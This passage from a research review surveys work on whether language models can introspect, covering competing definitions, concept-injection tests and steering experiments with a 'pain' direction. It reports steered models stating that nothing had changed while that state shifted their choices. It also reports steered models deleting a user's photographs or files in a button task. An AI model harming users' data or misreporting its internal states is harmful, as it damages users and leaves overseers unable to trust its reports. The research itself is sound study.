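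Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) consider this too permissive in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. The group includes all three researchers behind the earlier study of grammatical judgements. In their example, someone who is shown a thermometer reading taken while they slept can correctly report a fever, but not by introspection. They require introspection to give information about internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

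In a repeat of the temperature test, four GPT and Gemini models nearly always said their temperature was "high" after writing a crazy sentence on request and "low" after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. Their judgements of their own temperature were no more accurate than chance or than other models' judgements of the same sentences.

Singh and colleagues also require privileged access but do not think it is enough. Every computation in a language model uses its activations, even those that nobody calls introspection, such as classifying a film review as positive or negative. So they also require second-order computation, in which the model forms a representation about one of its own representations.

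They illustrate the difference with reflection in programming languages. A gambling program might store its appetite for risk as the number 0.9 and use it in every choice. One line of code could print "I like risk" whenever the number exceeds 0.5. The message would be accurate and would depend on the right number, but the program would only be using a value. A reflective program could also obtain a description of the value, for instance that it represents an appetite for risk and affects certain choices.

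The two programs can't be told apart by their accuracy. Singh and colleagues compare the simpler one to a bimetallic strip, which bends when the temperature changes. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless a larger system uses it as a stand-in for temperature. They list three kinds of stronger evidence, none of them conclusive. First, in the risk-trained model, the supposed self-representation should respond to a preference for risk, regardless of how training produced it. Second, the model should use it elsewhere, for example to warn a client that its advice leans towards risk. Third, it should stay inactive when only the prompt is about risk.

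Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, rejects lightweight definitions altogether. Her targets include one by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current mental states in a way that lets it use the information to control its behaviour. They count lasting states that are not active at the moment as current, so a dormant preference could qualify. Zakharova offers three objections and considers each sufficient:

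- Introspection needs a subject that persists while it happens. A conversation with a language model is a series of separate processing events, possibly in different data centres, and the "I" in its replies resembles the narrator of a fictional diary.
- Someone who introspects cannot be mistaken about whose state it is. A model that infers its temperature from a text could make the same inference about another model's text.
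- Many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting, so a definition based on self-monitoring covers far too much.

The objection about a persistent subject seems weakest for traits. The model uses the same weights every time it runs, in every data centre, so the tendency persists even if no subject does. The objection about mistaken identity is more serious, because a prompt about daring investments could lead the model to wrongly represent the user's taste for risk as its own.

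The standards give different verdicts on the three routes by which a preference can reach a report:

| Standard | Self-simulation | Stored self-description | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | Meets it | Meets it if the state behind the choices also produces the description | Meets it |
| Advantage over an outsider at equal cost | Depends on the trait | Could meet it | Depends on the trait |
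| Second-order computation | Fails | Not shown | Not shown |
| Persistent subject that cannot mistake whose state it is | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Comșa and Shanahan explicitly allow a system to simulate its likely actions, but Singh and colleagues explicitly exclude this because a model that simulates its choice gets its answer from an ordinary first-order computation. Singh and colleagues leave the case of stored self-knowledge open. The other verdicts follow from the definitions.

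Under the standard based on computation, the method that involves the least looking inward could give a model the greatest advantage over an outsider. An outsider can offer the model one gamble using about as much computation as asking it for a one-word self-description. If the model always takes the risky option, that gamble is as informative as the self-report. If it does so 60% of the time, one choice reveals little about the rate. A self-estimate with a typical error of ten percentage points would then be as informative as about 25 gambles, and a model could produce one in a single forward pass by recalling a stored figure. Song and colleagues accept that their definition does not capture every intuition about extreme cases. The problem is mostly theoretical so far, because untrained models have been poor at estimating their own rates of behaviour.

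Much also depends on what the outside observer is allowed to do. Singh and colleagues point out that an observer limited to one conversation could not have found the random decision weights in the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. An observer who could sample the model's choices could estimate those weights, as Plunkett's team did.

### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers rarely know exactly which internal state a self-report should match. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey avoided this problem by adding a known state to the model's activations. Lindsey told Claude models in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injected vector for a word was the activations on "Tell me about" followed by that word, minus the average for other words.

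With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. Injections also did not make the models answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the result.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The influence must run inside the network and not through the model's own output, which rules out the temperature example. The description must also come from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about love", and not just from a tendency to say "love". If someone injects "love" and the model completes "I am thinking about" with that word, the tendency alone could explain the answer.

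Asking whether there is an injected thought makes this explanation less likely, because the model has to say yes before it names anything. Lindsey regards success as indirect evidence that the model represents the state internally, and acknowledges that the experiments do not show this directly. "Risk or safety?" has the same weakness as the "love" example, since an impulse to say "risk" would produce the right answer. Bozoukov and colleagues' scale from 0 to 100 is a somewhat better test because the model has to turn any such impulse into a number, though it might do the same when rating a stranger.

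A model can detect a state without identifying it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two of the largest open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". The wrong answers tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words with no apparent connection to the injected concept.

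Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Putting the injected word into the model's earlier reply generally helped it name the concept more than it helped it detect the injection. The model's reports of an injection are not entirely reliable evidence of detection. With one setting that worked well for detection, Qwen also falsely claimed to feel as though it had hands 29% of the time, though it never made such false claims as often as it reported injections at that layer.

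Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect the injection at all. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these as injections too. When the models could also choose "textual manipulation", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. This test can neither establish nor rule out second-order computation. A model could pass by learning to recognise some sign of an injection without representing its own state, or fail because it represents its state without knowing where that state came from.

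Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. In their view, a report is introspective if it depends on the internal change by an internal route and does more than translate that change directly into an answer. They injected a vector for a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Average accuracy on injected trials was 44% to 66% in three models, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions. Random vectors of the same length gave results below chance, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the models' success. These figures come from concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well.

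Some attention heads in the middle layers, called gate heads, influenced whether the model reported any position, while one or two later "router" heads helped determine which position it named. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads supplied the location. So information about an internal change can reach a network's late layers without appearing in its answer.

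This helps explain how a report can depend on an internal state, but it may not apply to traits. An injected vector stands out because it affects one position or begins partway through a conversation. A vector from fine-tuning may be present at every token, leaving the model no normal text for comparison. Even if the model did detect something unusual, that would not be enough to identify it as a preference for risk.

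### A state that changes choices but not reports

In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) tested a state with more serious consequences, pain. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from those of fear, sadness and other states. Calling it a pain direction does not imply that the models feel anything. Ferrara added it to the activations of Llama and Qwen models during neutral tasks, then asked them in a new turn what, if anything, had changed.

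Steering also changes what a model writes, so the model might infer from its own gloomy answer that something was wrong. To control for this, Ferrara had the same model make a second report after reading the same transcript without the vector. Ferrara tested the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in 36 combinations of model, question wording and injection strength. In 35 combinations, no report named pain. In the other, the model named pain in four of 120 trials with the vector and three of 120 with the transcript alone. Qwen2.5 32B, with and without an extra adapter, never named pain in 2,880 trials.

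The information was still present at the last token before the report, where a linear probe separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The vector also influenced behaviour. Qwen2.5 32B had to choose between a button that deleted the user's photographs and one that turned on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain direction and 29% with a sadness direction of the same length.

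Ferrara also kept the vector active while the model answered the question about itself. As a control, the model was steered in the same way while it judged the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. A similar control would show whether a risk-trained model also describes other people as risk-seeking. At the strength used in the earlier work, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named it in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of the passage. Only Qwen2.5 7B with an adapter that removes its trained denial of feelings named pain significantly more often about itself than about the passage, by 2.2 percentage points.

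"Pain" may not be the best name for what the vector does. In a test with Llama, none of 160 completions of "I feel:" contained a word for physical pain, but at the usual strength nine of ten under the pain direction contained words such as "guilty" or "worthless". Those answers would have failed a test that required the word "pain". But the choice of name does not explain why the models so often reported no change. With the vector active at the usual strength, 93.6% of Llama's reports and all of those from Qwen2.5 32B without the adapter stated that nothing had changed.

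A model can be trained to report this state in words, whether the training uses an existing route or creates one. After training on 80 tasks, an adapter reported the injected states perfectly on 40 new tasks. However, it did not learn to report internal states in general. Ferrara trained a Qwen adapter on six directions and tested it on five others. With the wording used in training, the adapter named the new directions correctly in at most 6% of trials. It labelled sadness as pain every time. The self-report adapters had a similar weakness and often described an unfamiliar model as though it came from their training set.

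### Accurate descriptions from other sources

A description can be right even if the state it describes contributed nothing to it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, used factual questions, such as which currency a country has, to examine methods in which one language model describes the activations of another. With Llama 3 8B in both roles, a method that trains the describer averaged 64% correct, and a method without training averaged 38%. Llama also averaged 64% when it received the original text instead of the activations.

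In a further test, the describer could succeed only by using knowledge that the other model had added to its activations, but the descriptions reflected the describer's own knowledge. A description of a model as helpful and cautious could likewise come from what the describer has learned about AI assistants. This objection is weaker for the hidden topics that Goel and colleagues recovered, because nothing in the question identified the topic.

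Singh and colleagues found a related problem in experiments where a model learns from examples to predict labels computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings did at least as well as the model. In another version, the labels came from a probe trained to recognise ethical violations. When the researchers shuffled the probe's training labels, its output no longer matched anything meaningful in the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the most common answer.

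*Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026) points out that for any pattern of reports about an internal state, a rule using only the prompt could produce the same pattern. The accuracy of reports therefore does not show that they depend on the state. To test that, an experimenter has to vary the state and the prompt separately.

That study asked three open models what they would say if someone steered them towards joy, anger, fear or calm. Examples from the wrong emotion shifted their answers towards that emotion, in Llama by nearly 14% of the difference between the two emotions' typical answers. Nobody steered the models while they answered, so they had no such state to read. The result therefore shows how they predict a hypothetical state, and is weaker evidence about how they report a present one.

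The risk experiments vary the state but keep the prompt the same, so a rule that used only the prompt could not explain why the risky and safe copies answer differently.

### Lasting preferences and momentary feelings

Accurate reports about preferences are not evidence that reports about feelings are reliable. Singh and colleagues note that the decision-weight experiment concerns stable traits, not the computation in any single forward pass. A model could have learned an accurate description of what it tends to choose and still be unable to report a state that began a moment ago. A model could also be able to report a current state but not a preference. The states in Ferrara's experiments were present in the activations when the model was questioned, whereas a preference may not be active then.

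The two kinds of report also differ in how easily one can check them. If a model says it prefers risk, an auditor can offer it gambles and count how often it accepts. But there is usually no record of a model's true state to compare with its report that it feels calm. Lindsey and Ferrara had such a record only because they injected the state themselves.

Training can also change what a model says about its feelings without changing the feelings it is supposed to report. In Ferrara's experiments, the adapter that removes Qwen2.5 7B's denial of feelings mostly replaced that trained response with another. One question included "a pattern with no emotional character" as a possible answer. The ordinary model never chose it, but the model with the adapter chose it in 90% to 96% of trials in every condition, including those with no injection.

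Ferrara concludes that the reports in these experiments were insensitive to the injected state. A model's statement that nothing is wrong would therefore be poor evidence, in an assessment of AI welfare, that such a state is absent. The choice between the photographs and the lamp was more informative, but tests of behaviour also need careful controls. In an earlier version of the button task, Qwen2.5 32B with the pain direction injected could press a button that promised relief but deleted the user's files, or one connected to nothing. It deleted the files in 67.3% of trials when the prompt described the relief button first, and in 9.4% when the prompt described it second.
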